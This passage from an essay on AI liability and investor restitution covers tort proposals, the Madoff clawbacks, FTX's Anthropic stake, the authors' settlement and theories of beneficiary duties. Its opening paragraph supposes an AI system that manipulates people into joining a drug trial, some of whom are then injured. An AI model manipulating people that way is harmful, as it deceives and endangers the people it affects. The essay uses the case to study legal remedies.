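Strict liability doesn't help if the harm is too large for anyone to pay for. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI is of this kind, and proposes punitive damages for near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough people honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The case reveals a risk of a much larger disaster, and whoever was responsible would pay for that risk as well as for the injuries.

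Damages for near misses can cover the full cost of a catastrophe only if near misses are common enough. Suppose a company can pay at most $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, damages of $10 billion each time would add up to the full cost. If there are only ten, they would total $100 billion, or 1% of it. Weil accepts that society might then need something like the approval regulators require for new drugs.

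Under Weil's proposal, a company would owe these damages after the first injury rather than only after a catastrophe, but it would still owe nothing when it skips the tests. Compulsory insurance would come closer to charging for the risk itself, because the company would start paying before it had hurt anyone. Harvard College (2026), announcing a talk by Weil, describes a framework with insurance requirements that increase with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities.

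Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence law with qualifications but argues that lawsuits can't govern frontier AI adequately and in some respects make things worse. Ramakrishnan wants the government or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce the risks before harm occurs.

Friedman proposes that if an AI company can't cover the damage from a catastrophe, the other frontier companies should have to pay the rest, in shares based on how risky each of them was. If the damage is $500 billion and the responsible company can pay $200 billion, a rival that accounts for a fifth of the remaining companies' risk would owe $60 billion of the $300 billion shortfall. Friedman hopes that companies would therefore watch one another and share safety tools. The plan might instead tempt a company to take more risks, because its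 rivals would bear some of the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is to make rivals pay only after the responsible company has run out of money.

Weil's and Friedman's proposals would affect shareholders only through the value of their shares, without requiring them to pay anything themselves. Suppose that, before the fund sells, other investors expect future damages to reduce the value of its stake by $20 million on average. They will pay $80 million for it instead of $100 million, and the fund's gain from the skipped tests shrinks from $30 million to $10 million. If nobody expects the damages, the buyer bears the loss, as the university did when the regulators stepped in.

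Friedman's plan could also charge people who gained nothing from the wrong. A careful rival may have lost customers to the reckless company, but the rival's shareholders would still help pay for the disaster. This is consistent with Friedman's defense of the plan, which is based on its effect on companies' behavior, but it shows how far the plan is from the beneficiary pays principle.

### Three ways to treat the $30 million

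The liability proposals leave the fund to decide what to do with its gain. Suppose its managers think there is a 30% chance that the company had a duty to run the tests it skipped. They could follow Goodin and Barry's probability-weighted rule and give up 30% of the gain now. They could also set aside the whole $30 million until they know more, or keep it and accept that they will owe something if anyone gets hurt. The table assumes that the company can't pay for any harm it does.

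| What happens | Pay 30% now | Hold it in reserve | Owe nothing until harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company had no duty to run the tests | The fund has given up $9 million it didn't owe | The fund gets $30 million back | The fund pays nothing |
| It had a duty, but nobody ever gets hurt | The fund keeps $21 million | The $30 million waits for a harm that never comes | The fund pays nothing |
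| The model injures people, who can still go to court | The $9 million has already gone elsewhere | Up to $30 million is available | The fund owes up to $30 million, if it still has the money |
| A catastrophe leaves nobody to collect | The $9 million may have made the catastrophe less likely | Nobody receives the $30 million | The fund pays nothing |

The 30% is the chance that the company did wrong, not the chance that the model will hurt someone. If the managers used a 1% chance of injury instead, they would give up only $300,000, and they would be assuming that the company does wrong only if somebody gets hurt.

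Paying now is the only option that can help prevent the harm, for example by funding safety work. But the $9 million the fund pays now won't be available to compensate people if the model later injures them. If the fund then pays them the full $30 million, it will have paid $39 million in total, which is more than it gained. If it limits its total payments to $30 million, the injured people can get at most $21 million from it.

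A reserve keeps the money available for anyone the model injures, and the fund can take it back if the company turns out to have done nothing wrong. The managers would have to keep it out of AI shares, which might collapse just when the money was needed. But a reserve is no use in a catastrophe that leaves nobody to make or receive payments. It also has no obvious end date, because a model that has done no harm in ten years might still do some later. And if exposing people to the danger was already wrong, the fund is keeping money that Goodin and Barry think it should give up as soon as it can.

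A rule that investors owe nothing until harm occurs is best for innocent investors, because they never pay for a disaster that doesn't happen. But if the main danger is catastrophe, they will probably not pay after a disaster either. Suppose a fund invests in an AI company whose model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster so large that the company collapses and the courts stop working, and otherwise harms nobody. The fund pays nothing in either case, however reckless the company was.

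The best choice therefore depends on the harm the managers fear. If the model is likely to injure people who could still make a claim, a reserve with a fixed end date seems fairest, perhaps with the fund giving up a share of the money at the end if it still doesn't know whether the company did wrong. If the managers mainly fear a catastrophe that nobody could pay for afterwards, they have a better reason to spend some of the money now on making it less likely.

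## What courts take back from innocent and knowing recipients

A court would probably not make the fund's managers give up the $30 million. Courts sometimes take money from people who did nothing wrong, but usually only when they can trace a victim's money to the recipient and the recipient gave nothing of equal value for it.

These rules are useful evidence about what people morally owe, because judges have worked them out over centuries of disputes between innocent people, but they don't settle the question. A court needs rules that are easy to apply and that let people plan, so it may let someone keep a gain because nobody can measure it or because the victim sued too late, and neither reason shows that the person deserves it.

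### Following stolen money

Tracing, which lets John claim Bill's old car in place of the stolen one, can also let victims claim a profit made with their property. In the English case *Foskett v McKeown* (2000), a property developer spent about £20,000 of his customers' money on premiums for his life insurance. When he killed himself, the policy paid out £1 million, which he had meant for his family. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, gave the customers the same share of the £1 million as the share of the premiums paid with their money, although the family had done nothing wrong.

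Tracing normally stops at a good-faith purchaser, someone who gave value without knowing about the wrong. A shop that unknowingly accepts a stolen $20 note for groceries can keep it. Buyers of stolen goods have less protection. They must return the item to its owner even if they lose what they paid for it, as Sepinwall (2012) points out in *Righting Others' Wrongs*. The law treats shares more like money, so an investor who buys them on a stock exchange without knowing of any theft generally keeps them. Otherwise every buyer would have to investigate all the previous owners.

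Someone who gave nothing in return may still have the defence of change of position. In *Lipkin Gorman v Karpnale* (1991), a solicitor stole from his firm's client account and gambled the money away at a London casino, which didn't know the money was stolen. English law at the time treated gambling contracts as void, so the House of Lords held that the casino hadn't given value for the bets. But because the casino had paid out on the bets he won, it had to repay only about £150,000, roughly what it had won from him overall.

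The defence protects people who spent money they honestly thought was theirs and wouldn't otherwise have spent. A charity that receives a stolen $10,000 and puts on an extra concert may not have to repay it. If it spent the money on its electricity bill, it probably would have to repay it, because it had to pay the bill anyway. A charity that knew about the theft couldn't use the defence in either case.

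### The Madoff winners

Courts had to decide how much to take back from investors who knew nothing about Bernard Madoff's fraud. Sepinwall explains that from the 1990s at the latest, Madoff bought no shares for his customers. He sent them statements showing average growth of 12% and paid their withdrawals with other customers' deposits. When the scheme collapsed in December 2008, the 4,800 customers with open accounts had put in $20 billion and thought they had $65 billion.

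Irving Picard, the trustee recovering the money, filed more than a thousand clawback suits, many of them against people who had no reason to suspect Madoff. He let innocent customers keep withdrawals up to the amount they had deposited but demanded the rest to help repay customers who had withdrawn less than they put in. Kenneth Feinberg, who ran the compensation fund for victims of the September 11 attacks, described this as "taking from Peter to pay Paul." A customer who had deposited $1 million and withdrawn $1.6 million, for example, would owe $600,000.

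Customers who hadn't acted in good faith could lose their original deposits as well. Fred Wilpon and Saul Katz, part owners of the New York Mets, ran a company that had deposited roughly $700 million and withdrawn roughly $1 billion. Picard sued for the whole $1 billion, arguing that they knew or should have known about the fraud, which they denied. A judge capped his recovery at $384 million, and in 2012 they settled for $162 million.

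The law therefore matches Pasternak's view that people who know about a wrong can owe more than they gained from it. It also matches Butt's view that innocent people shouldn't end up worse off than if they had never been involved, at least if we ignore what they could have earned elsewhere.

Sepinwall mainly objects that the law singles out these investors. Someone who innocently profits from another kind of financial fraud can keep the profit unless the company goes bankrupt. Picard compared the Madoff winners with people who receive a windfall or buy stolen goods. Sepinwall replies that the winners had invested their own savings, and that dollars, unlike a stolen painting, aren't unique. Other critics worry about customers who spent their withdrawals years ago.

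Madoff made no investments, so every dollar of "profit" came from another customer, which makes Picard's suits easier to defend than Sepinwall allows. But the fund's extra $30 million also came from another investor, the university, and the fund could keep it because it had sold real shares and knew nothing about the skipped tests. Bankruptcy is a convenient time to collect money, since a trustee is already dividing up what is left, but that doesn't explain why one innocent investor should pay and another shouldn't.

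Sepinwall would remove the inconsistency by having everyone who profits in the market help cover losses from fraud, since usually only luck separates the winners from the losers. This would be fairer between investors, but it would give up the idea that gaining from a particular wrong creates a special duty, because someone who made money from a supermarket chain would contribute just as a Madoff winner did.

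### Disgorgement when nobody has lost money

The SEC can ask courts to make people who break securities law give up their profits. The Supreme Court upheld this power in *Liu v. SEC* (2020) but set two limits, described in Merschat's *(Dis)Incentivizing Securities Fraud*. Courts must deduct the wrongdoer's legitimate business expenses, and they must award the money for victims. If a fraud brings in $10 million and the wrongdoer has $4 million of such expenses, the court can take at most $6 million.

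Judges have since disagreed about whether anyone must have lost money before a court can order disgorgement. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, held in *SEC v. Govil* (2023) that someone must have. A New York judge later refused to make the cryptocurrency company Ripple Labs give up $876 million because the harm to investors was speculative, though she imposed a penalty of about $125 million. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, had already decided that a 2021 law removed the limits that *Liu* placed on disgorgement. Merschat (2025) agrees, and argues that the limits let fraudsters keep their profits when their victims are hard to identify.

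The judges disagree, much as Butt does with Goodin and Barry, about whether a gain can be taken when there is no loss to repair. The Second Circuit and Butt require a loss, while Merschat, Goodin and Barry do not. But Merschat, unlike Goodin and Barry, would take the gain to deter wrongdoers, and taking money from an investor who didn't know about a fraud does little to deter fraud.

The SEC can also recover the proceeds of a fraud from an innocent person, called a relief defendant, but only if that person has no legitimate claim to the money. Receiving it as a gift usually doesn't create such a claim, but buying shares at the market price does. An AI company that skips safety tests may not have broken securities law unless it misled investors about doing so.

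### What limited liability protects

A court order requiring an AI company to pay for harm it caused normally doesn't extend to its shareholders, because the law treats the company as a separate person with its own debts. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares, but they don't have to pay what the company owes.

Suppose the fund sells its stake for $100 million, and the company then injures thousands of people and goes bankrupt owing them $2 billion. The injured people can claim whatever the company still has. They can't claim the fund's $100 million, or even the $30 million of it that came from the skipped tests, because the university paid that money, not the company. If the company had paid the fund a dividend when it was already insolvent, a trustee might recover it, since the fund gave nothing in return.

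Courts also occasionally hold owners liable when the owners have used a company as a front for their own affairs, and a shareholder who personally takes part in a wrong is liable for it. A fund with a small stake and no say in the company's decisions is unlikely to fall under either exception.

There are good practical reasons for limited liability. Few people would buy $500 worth of shares if they could lose their house when the company failed. But this is a reason not to make investors pay more than they put in, and it gives much less support to letting them keep every gain. The fund could give up $30 million and still have made $60 million on its investment. Lenders also know that a company's shareholders won't cover its debts and can charge more interest for the risk, while someone injured by an AI model made no such bargain.

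### FTX's shares in Anthropic

One of the largest early investments in Anthropic came from a company whose founder was stealing from its customers. In late 2021 Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, put $500 million into Anthropic for a 13.5% stake (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*). He invested through his trading firm, Alameda Research. According to Huxiu's *史上最遗憾一笔投资* (2026), Anthropic had about 40 staff at the time and used the money for early research.

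In November 2022 FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, which exposed an $8 billion shortfall in their accounts. Bankman-Fried is serving a 25-year sentence for fraud and conspiracy. Grigera Naón writes that when Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic, he was also illegally using customers' money for many other bets. To establish that their money paid for the Anthropic shares, customers would still have to trace their deposits through Alameda's accounts.

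By 2024 Anthropic had issued so many new shares that FTX's stake had shrunk to about 8%. FTX's bankruptcy estate, which was raising money to repay customers, sold about two-thirds of the stake that March for $884 million. Blockworks' *FTX to sell $884M of Anthropic shares* listed a fund linked to the Abu Dhabi government as the biggest buyer, at nearly $500 million, and the trading firm Jane Street as a buyer of nearly $100 million in shares. The estate later sold the rest for about $450 million. It received about $1.34 billion in all, roughly $840 million more than FTX had paid.

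Those shares are now worth about 40 times as much. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) valued them at $43.28 billion on the first day of trading, when the price closed at $97.17. That implies about 445 million shares. Huxiu gives the original number as 44.5 million, so each share has apparently become ten. At the December 3 price:

445 million × $121.04 ≈ $53.9 billion

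This is about 2.5% of the company. EconoTimes' *FTX Estate’s Anthropic Sale Returned $1.3 Billion; Stake Would Be $117.6 Billion* (2026) gives a much higher figure because it applies FTX's 2024 share, 7.84%, to a $1.5 trillion valuation. That calculation does not account for the shares Anthropic has issued since.

| Who gained | What they gained | What the legal rules would take |
|---|---|---|
| The bankruptcy estate, for customers and other creditors | About $840 million more than FTX paid | All of it goes to the people FTX owed |
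| The buyers in 2024 | About $52.6 billion on paper, if they kept their shares | Nothing, because they paid for shares in a court-approved sale |
| Anthropic | $500 million when it was small | Nothing, if it didn't know about any theft, because it gave shares in return |

If customers could show that their money bought the shares, tracing would let them claim the $840 million profit as well as the original $500 million, much as the developer's customers shared in his life insurance. But tracing wouldn't give them a claim against the buyers. Clawbacks wouldn't help either, since the buyers and Anthropic both gave value for what they got. Disgorgement is limited to a wrongdoer's own profits, and the buyers made theirs after FTX had lost the shares. Limited liability protected FTX's own shareholders, including the venture capital firms Sequoia and Paradigm, from having to pay towards its shortfall.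 Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* reported that such firms had long since written off the roughly $2 billion they put in.

The buyers gained far more than anyone else, but perhaps not much of their gain came from the fraud. They could buy because FTX's collapse forced a sale. Suppose, for illustration, that this made the shares 10% cheaper. The discount would have been worth about $150 million in 2024 and about $5.4 billion today, because it let the buyers get more shares for their money. Anyone who had spent the same amount on Anthropic shares at full price and kept them would also have made the other $47 billion or so.

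It is also uncertain whether the customers still have an uncompensated loss. According to *Defunct crypto exchange FTX begins to repay customers* (McGrath, 2025), the estate planned to pay out as much as $16.5 billion in total, but it valued customers' holdings at the prices of November 11, 2022. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim based on a price of about $17,000, although bitcoin was trading at $96,000 when repayments began in February 2025. Such customers could recover everything they were legally owed, but many who would have kept their bitcoin still have far less than they would have had without the fraud. On Butt's view, then, anyone who gained from the fraud might still owe them something.

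Anthropic's own gain is harder to measure. If another investor would have offered $500 million on the same terms, the company gained nothing from Bankman-Fried's money in particular. If nobody else would have, the money may have helped it survive or grow faster, and every later shareholder's return may partly depend on that money. But Anthropic gave a 13.5% stake in exchange, so its position is closer to that of the shop with the stolen note than to the developer's family.

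### Training on other people's work

FTX's customers may have paid for Anthropic's early growth without knowing it. The writers and artists whose work AI companies use for training have a similar complaint, though nobody took money from them. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan, in *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (2025), argue that the companies should pay for the work even if they didn't infringe copyright.

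They think copyright law offers only two outcomes, both bad. If training infringes copyright, courts could stop it and award enormous damages, which might end generative AI. If training counts as fair use, a legal exception that allows some unlicensed copying, creators get nothing and have less reason to produce new work. That would hurt AI companies too, because models trained on too much AI-generated material may deteriorate.

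The law of unjust enrichment would offer something in between. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan argue that because the creators didn't mean to give their work away and the companies benefited from it, the companies should pay roughly what the two sides would have agreed in a fair bargain. Creators couldn't stop the training, though. If a licence for a novel would have cost $500, the company would owe the novelist $500, however much it earned from the model. The company would be paying for something it used, so the claim doesn't depend on it having done wrong. This makes the argument easier to accept than the beneficiary pays principle, but much less relevant to shareholders, who didn't use the creators' work themselves.

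Many creators make the more serious accusation that training is theft. Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, points out that training can be theft only if it violates a property right. Such a right is hard to define, because models extract patterns from works without necessarily storing copies, and human artists learn from other people's work too. The philosopher James McIntyre had suggested that websites can forbid automated copying, just as galleries can forbid photography. Bozenhard objects that this protects websites more than artists, since few artists can control what Instagram does with their pictures.

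Bozenhard proposes instead that human creators are responsible for how they use others' work. We can blame a plagiarist or ask a novelist to justify borrowing a plot, but we can't hold an AI model responsible for anything. This gives a reason to treat human learning differently from AI training, but it doesn't show that training takes something that belongs to the artist. Bozenhard leaves open what property right might follow. Without one, it is hard to say that shareholders hold the proceeds of a theft.

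Anthropic's settlement with authors concerned a narrower wrong, downloading books from pirate libraries. According to Record of Record, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on legally acquired books was fair use but refused to excuse the pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, and a judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, before costs. By April, rights holders had claimed 91.3% of the works. They gave up claims about past copying for training but kept claims about what the models produce and about anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025.

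The authors may have to wait for their money. According to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026), their lawyers had said that payments would begin at the end of 2026 at the earliest and would come in two stages because Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists three appeals filed in August. Two concern lawyers' fees, but the third, from an author, also challenges the size of the payments and the exclusion of some books, and could cause a longer delay.

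A legal settlement can leave moral claims unresolved. The pirated collections contained millions of books, but only those registered in time with the US Copyright Office qualified for the settlement. Suppose Anthropic downloaded similar books by two novelists, and one of the publishers had forgotten to register its book. One novelist shares about $3,000 with the publisher, and the other gets nothing. Anthropic treated both novelists the same way, so if it wronged one, it wronged the other. On Barry and Wiens's view, the unpaid novelist would still have a claim, which might extend to shareholders.

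Neither the novelist nor the authors in the settlement have a legal claim against Anthropic's shareholders. Anthropic owes the $1.5 billion, and its shareholders bear the cost only because their company has less money. The cost is about 8 cents for a share that now costs $121, and investors who sold before anyone expected a settlement paid none of it.

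## How much AI investors would owe, and to whom

The fund's managers will probably have to decide for themselves whether to give up the $30 million, since no court is likely to make them. What they should do depends on which theory they accept.

### One gain, several answers

Suppose the fund sold its stake for $100 million and put the money in the bank. The table covers three cases and assumes that no other investor will pay anything. In the first, the skipped precautions hurt nobody. In the second, they injured people, and the company has paid for all but $10 million of the losses and can't pay the rest. In the third, the company went bankrupt and left injured people with $400 million in unpaid losses.

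| Theory | Nobody hurt | $10 million unpaid | $400 million unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butt | Nothing | $10 million | $30 million |
| Goodin and Barry | $30 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Barry and Wiens | Nothing, unless keeping the gain sustains a wrong | Something, on the same condition | Something, on the same condition |
| Knight | Depends on luck, not on the wrong | Depends on luck, not on the wrong | Depends on luck, not on the wrong |
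| Pasternak, if the fund knew | No compensation, though accepting the gain may have been wrong | $10 million | $30 million, and perhaps more |

On Butt's view, as Parr summarises it, the fund owes either its gain or the victims' remaining loss, whichever is smaller.

It is less clear how investors should divide the $10 million shortfall. Suppose those who sold in time together made $300 million from the skipped precautions, and the fund's share was $30 million. Because the fund received a tenth of the gains, paying a tenth of the shortfall, or $1 million, seems fair. But if the others refuse to pay, the injured people are still $9 million short, and the fund could pay that too and keep $20 million of its gain. Butt's reasons for asking beneficiaries to pay apply just as well to the $9 million, though the fund would then have a fair complaint against the other investors.

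Goodin and Barry's figure is $30 million in every column. If the managers think there is only a 40% chance that the gain was wrongful, the probability-weighted rule reduces it:

0.40 × $30 million = $12 million

The managers may also be unsure how much the fund gained. If $10 million and $50 million seem equally likely, the average is still $30 million and the weighted payment is still $12 million. But if they later learn for certain that the company did wrong and that the fund gained $50 million from it, they should give up the remaining $38 million.

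Barry and Wiens do not specify how much beneficiaries owe. If keeping the gain sustains a wrong, what is owed depends on whether the victims' claims remain unmet, not on how well their lives have gone overall. In one of their examples, the theft of John's car leads him by chance to someone who changes his life for the better, but Susan, who has the car, must still return it. Similarly, someone who lost $5,000 because of an unsafe model would still have a claim even if they found a better job while dealing with the loss.

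On Knight's view, an investor who made $30 million because a careful company happened to find a better algorithm could owe as much as the fund does. But luck egalitarians object to the results of risks that people didn't choose to take, and the fund chose the risk of investing in AI. Knight discusses a similar problem in a note on a case where Oliver steals Daniella's car and gives his old one to Heloise. A referee asked what would follow if Heloise disliked Oliver and had been courting him only for presents, since her gain would then come from a gamble she chose. Knight replies that Oliver never became entitled to the stolen car, so he couldn't make Heloise entitled to anything by passing on the benefit, which means her gamble failed.

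The fund could be in the same position. It took a risk and won, so perhaps it can keep the $60 million it would have made from a careful company. But if the company had no right to profit by endangering people, it couldn't pass that right to its shareholders. The wrongdoing then matters after all, because it is the only thing that separates the $30 million from the $60 million. Knight can still say that the $30 million should go to unlucky people in general, whether or not the company hurt them.

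If the managers knew about the skipped precautions, Pasternak's argument supports asking the fund for more than $30 million, but it gives no formula. Suppose the company leaves $400 million unpaid and all the investors who sold in time give up their $300 million. If the fund and three others knew, the four could divide the remaining $100 million equally. The fund would then pay $55 million in total and still have $45 million from its $10 million investment.

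Unterreiner suggests that how much people must give up may vary in proportion to their intent in acquiring and using the gain. A fund that bought its stake to campaign for more testing might then owe less than one that chose the company for its recklessness. Goodin and Pasternak's argument could apply even to an investor whose contract forbade selling, if that investor planned in the wrong way to profit. It is hard to see how anyone would convert such differences in intent into dollar amounts.

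### Paper profits, losses and taxes

If the fund still holds its shares, it has gained the $30 million only on paper. Suppose it pays $30 million out of its other money, and a newspaper then reveals the skipped precautions. The stake falls from $100 million to $70 million, which is what it would have been worth if the company had been careful. The payment has therefore left the fund $30 million worse off than if there had been no wrong, which Butt's limit is supposed to prevent.

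Giving away 30% of the shares would reduce the problem but not remove it. After the fall, the fund's remaining shares would be worth $49 million, $21 million less than the stake in a careful company. Selling everything first would protect the fund, but only by passing the loss to a buyer. If the managers knew about the skipped tests and the buyer didn't, they would be taking advantage of the buyer and might be breaking insider trading law.

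The fund would do better to commit now to paying whatever part of the gain it still has when it sells. The commitment would need a final date, because an investor who never sells can still borrow against the shares and spend the money. Once the facts are public, a fund that owns listed shares can't easily claim that it has to wait.

Losses elsewhere in the portfolio usually don't change how much the fund owes. If it lost $50 million on a drug company in the same year, it would have lost that money anyway, so the skipped precautions still left it $30 million better off. The loss matters only if the fund is now so short of money that paying would do serious damage, such as preventing it from paying pensions.

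Any loss the same wrong caused the investor should be subtracted from the gain. If the fund also owned shares in a careful rival, and those shares lost $12 million in value because the reckless company took the rival's customers, the fund's net gain from the wrong was only $18 million. An investor with shares in every AI company might have gained very little, since some of what one company gained came from the others.

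The fund may not have kept the whole gain. If it paid 20% tax on the $30 million, the government got $6 million. If the managers then took a fifth of the rest as their fee, they got $4.8 million and the fund's backers got $19.2 million. The government, the managers and the backers have all benefited from the wrong, but their shares add up to $30 million, so the gain should not be counted once for the fund and again for its backers.

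Those backers might be 64,000 pension savers with $300 each, many of whom have already spent it. Barry and Wiens consider a version of the driveway case in which you read in a note that the paving is a present from a friend, so you spend the $2,000 you had saved for the driveway on a holiday. They think you should still pay your neighbour something, perhaps the amount you would have been willing to spend on the holiday if you had already paid for the driveway. Similarly, a retired saver who spent the $300 on a weekend away might have been willing to pay only $100 for it without that gain, and so might owe only $100.

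It would be impractical to ask 64,000 people how much their weekends were worth. The managers could instead pay from the pool before dividing it, but they have a legal duty to act for the savers and might need the savers' consent.

Users of the model have gained too. Suppose the company released it two months early by skipping the tests, and a bookkeeper saves $25 a month by using it. The early release saved the bookkeeper $50, and 20 million such users would together have gained $1 billion, more than three times what the investors made. The bookkeeper resembles the shoppers who buy cheap clothes made in sweatshops, but has also paid for the service and been among the people it endangered.

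It is reasonable to ask investors first, because a small number of them hold large sums that they can easily transfer. Users may still owe something, but collecting $50 from a user such as a bookkeeper may cost more than $50.

### Why these victims?

Once the managers have agreed to give up $30 million, they have to decide who should get it. People injured by the company's model will ask for it. People who suffered the same injuries from a rival's model might ask too, if the rival has gone bankrupt and its investors have lost everything. The fund gained only from the wrong done to the first group, but both groups are equally badly off.

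Why should it matter that the fund's gain and certain people's losses came from the same wrong? Duus-Otterström calls this the common-source problem. In one example, Ada steals $100 from Bob and gives it to Clare, who knows nothing about the theft. A different thief steals $100 from David. Bob, Clare and David are all comfortably off, and Ada has disappeared. If Clare should give up the $100, should it go to Bob or David?

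One reason for Clare to give the money to Bob rather than David is to defeat Ada's plan. Suppose Ada found Bob annoying, so she took his money and gave it to Clare, the person Bob disliked most. Ada wanted Clare to gain and Bob to lose. Clare could defeat the first aim by giving the money to David, but she could defeat the second only by returning it to Bob. If Ada only wanted to give Clare a present, and took Bob's money because it was the easiest to take, giving it to David would defeat her plan just as well.

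This explanation gives little support to claims by victims of skipped safety tests. The managers may have wanted to launch sooner and enrich the shareholders, but they didn't want the model to injure anyone. The fund could defeat their plan by giving the money to almost anybody.

Duus-Otterström's other reason is weak restitution, which returns a gain to whoever would have had it without the injustice. This works well for authors whose books a company used without paying, if it should have paid them. It works less well for people injured by an untested model, because the fund's $30 million would never have gone to them. If the company had also wronged the shareholders of careful rivals by competing unfairly, weak restitution might require one group of rich investors to pay another while injured people got nothing.

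Injured people may have a stronger claim to the part of the gain that should have been spent on their safety. Suppose a landlord should have spent $5,000 on fire alarms but gave the money to a daughter instead, and a fire then injured the tenants. The $5,000 would never have belonged to the tenants, but the landlord owed it to them to spend it on their safety, so they seem to have a better claim to it than people injured in a fire across town. The same could be true of money that an AI company should have spent on tests. But if the fund's share of the testing costs would have been only $2 million, and the other $28 million of its gain came from the company launching before its rivals, this argument covers only the $2 million.

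Somebody else might also compensate the victims. Duus-Otterström returns to Sam, who got the better-paid job because Polly bribed the hiring committee to reject Adam. Sam could give the extra income to charity while Edna, who wasn't involved, gives Adam the same amount, which would repair Adam's loss. Duus-Otterström claims that Sam has a reason to choose Adam over Donna, whom somebody else cheated out of a similar job, but doesn't insist that only Sam can repair Adam's loss. If a rich donor has already paid everyone whom the company injured, the fund has no such reason to pay them again.

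Duus-Otterström thinks corrective justice is only somewhat important for innocent beneficiaries, and that other people's basic needs can easily outweigh it. The fund might therefore favour the company's own victims over equally comfortable victims of a rival company, but not over people who can't afford food.

### Is it unfair to favour them?

Parr thinks the fund shouldn't favour the company's victims even then. Suppose an embezzler takes equal sums from two people, gives half of the total to an innocent recipient and spends the other half on fine wine. At first, the recipient seems to have reason to treat both victims alike. Bank records then show that the recipient's money all came from the first victim, and that the second victim's money bought the wine. On the view that Parr criticises, the recipient must now fully compensate the first victim before giving the second anything. Parr thinks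 this is unfair to the second victim, who gets less only because of how the embezzler happened to spend the money.

Among AI companies, the unfairness could be large. If two reckless companies each caused $30 million in losses to people they injured, but only the first made money for its investors, its victims could recover $30 million while the other company's victims got nothing. Dividing the money equally would give each group $15 million. If the second group had suffered more, Parr would have even more reason to object to excluding them.

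A defender of the link could point to stolen paintings. If a thief takes one person's Picasso and another's Miró, destroys the Miró and gives you the Picasso, you should return the Picasso to its owner, even though the Miró's owner gets nothing. Parr agrees, but says this is because the painting still belongs to its owner. You would have to return it even if a gust of wind had carried it to you. The people whom the AI company injured don't own any of the fund's $30 million, so the example doesn't support their claim to it.

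Another reply is that everyone has a duty to help victims, so other people could make up what the second group lacks. Parr answers that if both groups must end up with equal compensation, the special link makes no difference to what they receive. This seems to overlook that the link could still determine who pays whom first. But Parr is right that the link matters a great deal if nobody else pays, and the fund's managers can't assume that somebody will.

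If the managers skipped the tests to enrich shareholders, the fund's gain is tainted on Parr's view. It should then go to victims of injustice before victims of bad luck, with more priority for those who suffered greater harm. The amount of harm can matter more than its cause. Parr thinks we shouldn't stop a murderer from killing one person if that means letting a tornado kill ten. The fund might therefore have a stronger reason to help refugees from an unjust war than people whom an AI model cheated out of a few hundred dollars.

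### Paying victims, funding safety or paying the public

Compensating injured people is the clearest way to repair a wrong. They can say what they have lost, refuse the money, and complain if it doesn't arrive. But there may be no injured people yet, or nobody may be able to prove which model hurt them.

Money for safety research can't undo an injury, but some of it might remove an existing danger. If a factory leaked a chemical into a town's reservoir and nobody had fallen ill, cleaning the reservoir would repair what the factory did. Fitting better valves at a factory in another town would prevent a different leak, and giving the town a library would be a gift, but neither would undo the first leak.

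Whether safety funding counts as repair depends on what it pays for. Finding and fixing dangerous flaws in the model the company released would count as repair. If thieves had already copied the model, money for vaccines or stronger computer security might still reduce the danger from it. Research into testing next year's models would be prevention. A general donation to an AI institute might be ordinary charity, however much good it did.

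The fund could owe the townspeople a clean reservoir even though none of them would receive any money. Similarly, it might owe protection rather than money to everyone the model endangered, since a cash payment to eight billion people would come to less than half a cent each. One person could waive their own claim to that protection, but not anyone else's.

This kind of debt fits Barry and Wiens's view better than Butt's, which applies only once somebody has suffered harm. Prevention is harder to describe as a debt, since people whom a future model might endanger don't have a claim based on last year's skipped tests. Goodin and Barry can still recommend prevention, as they recommend better safeguards at Harvard.

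The choice is hardest when people have already been hurt and the greater danger lies ahead. Suppose the fund could spend its $30 million either on compensating 300 people who have lost $100,000 each or on research that would reduce the chance of a pandemic by one in 100,000. If the pandemic would kill ten million people, the research would save 100 lives on average. Many people would choose the research, and they might be right. But the 300 would still have unpaid claims, and the fund would be spending money that might morally belong to them on other people's safety.

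Paying into public funds would relieve the managers of this decision. Butt points out that a government could confiscate the proceeds of injustice and help the worst-affected victims first, without matching each beneficiary with a victim. An individual investor can't do that. A government could also tax AI services to collect money from users without working out how much each had gained.

But the government may have no scheme for compensating these victims, and could spend the money on something unrelated, such as roads. The danger may also extend beyond the country that receives the tax. If an American company endangered people in Bangladesh, a payment to the US Treasury would do little for them. A public fund set aside for victims and for reducing the danger would be better than a payment into the general budget, especially if it could spend money abroad.

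If the fund still owns shares, its safety spending may help keep their price up. The spending still counts as payment, just as someone who repays a loan only to protect their credit rating has still repaid it. But the fund should subtract anything it gets back from what it counts as paid. If it donates $30 million to safety research and its shares rise in value by $8 million as a result, it has given up $22 million. If the donation also cuts its tax bill by $6 million, it has given up $16 million.

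A philanthropist can accept these advantages without owing anyone an explanation, but a debtor can't keep part of the money and still count all of it as paid. The fund could avoid much of the problem by selling its shares before paying for the research, or by letting people with no stake in the company choose the projects.

### Pledges from people who made money from AI

Some AI companies and investors have promised to give away far more than $30 million. The best-known proposal for companies is the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published in 2020. A company that signed it would promise to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits from AI. One possible threshold is annual profits equal to 1% of the world's total output, now more than $1 trillion.

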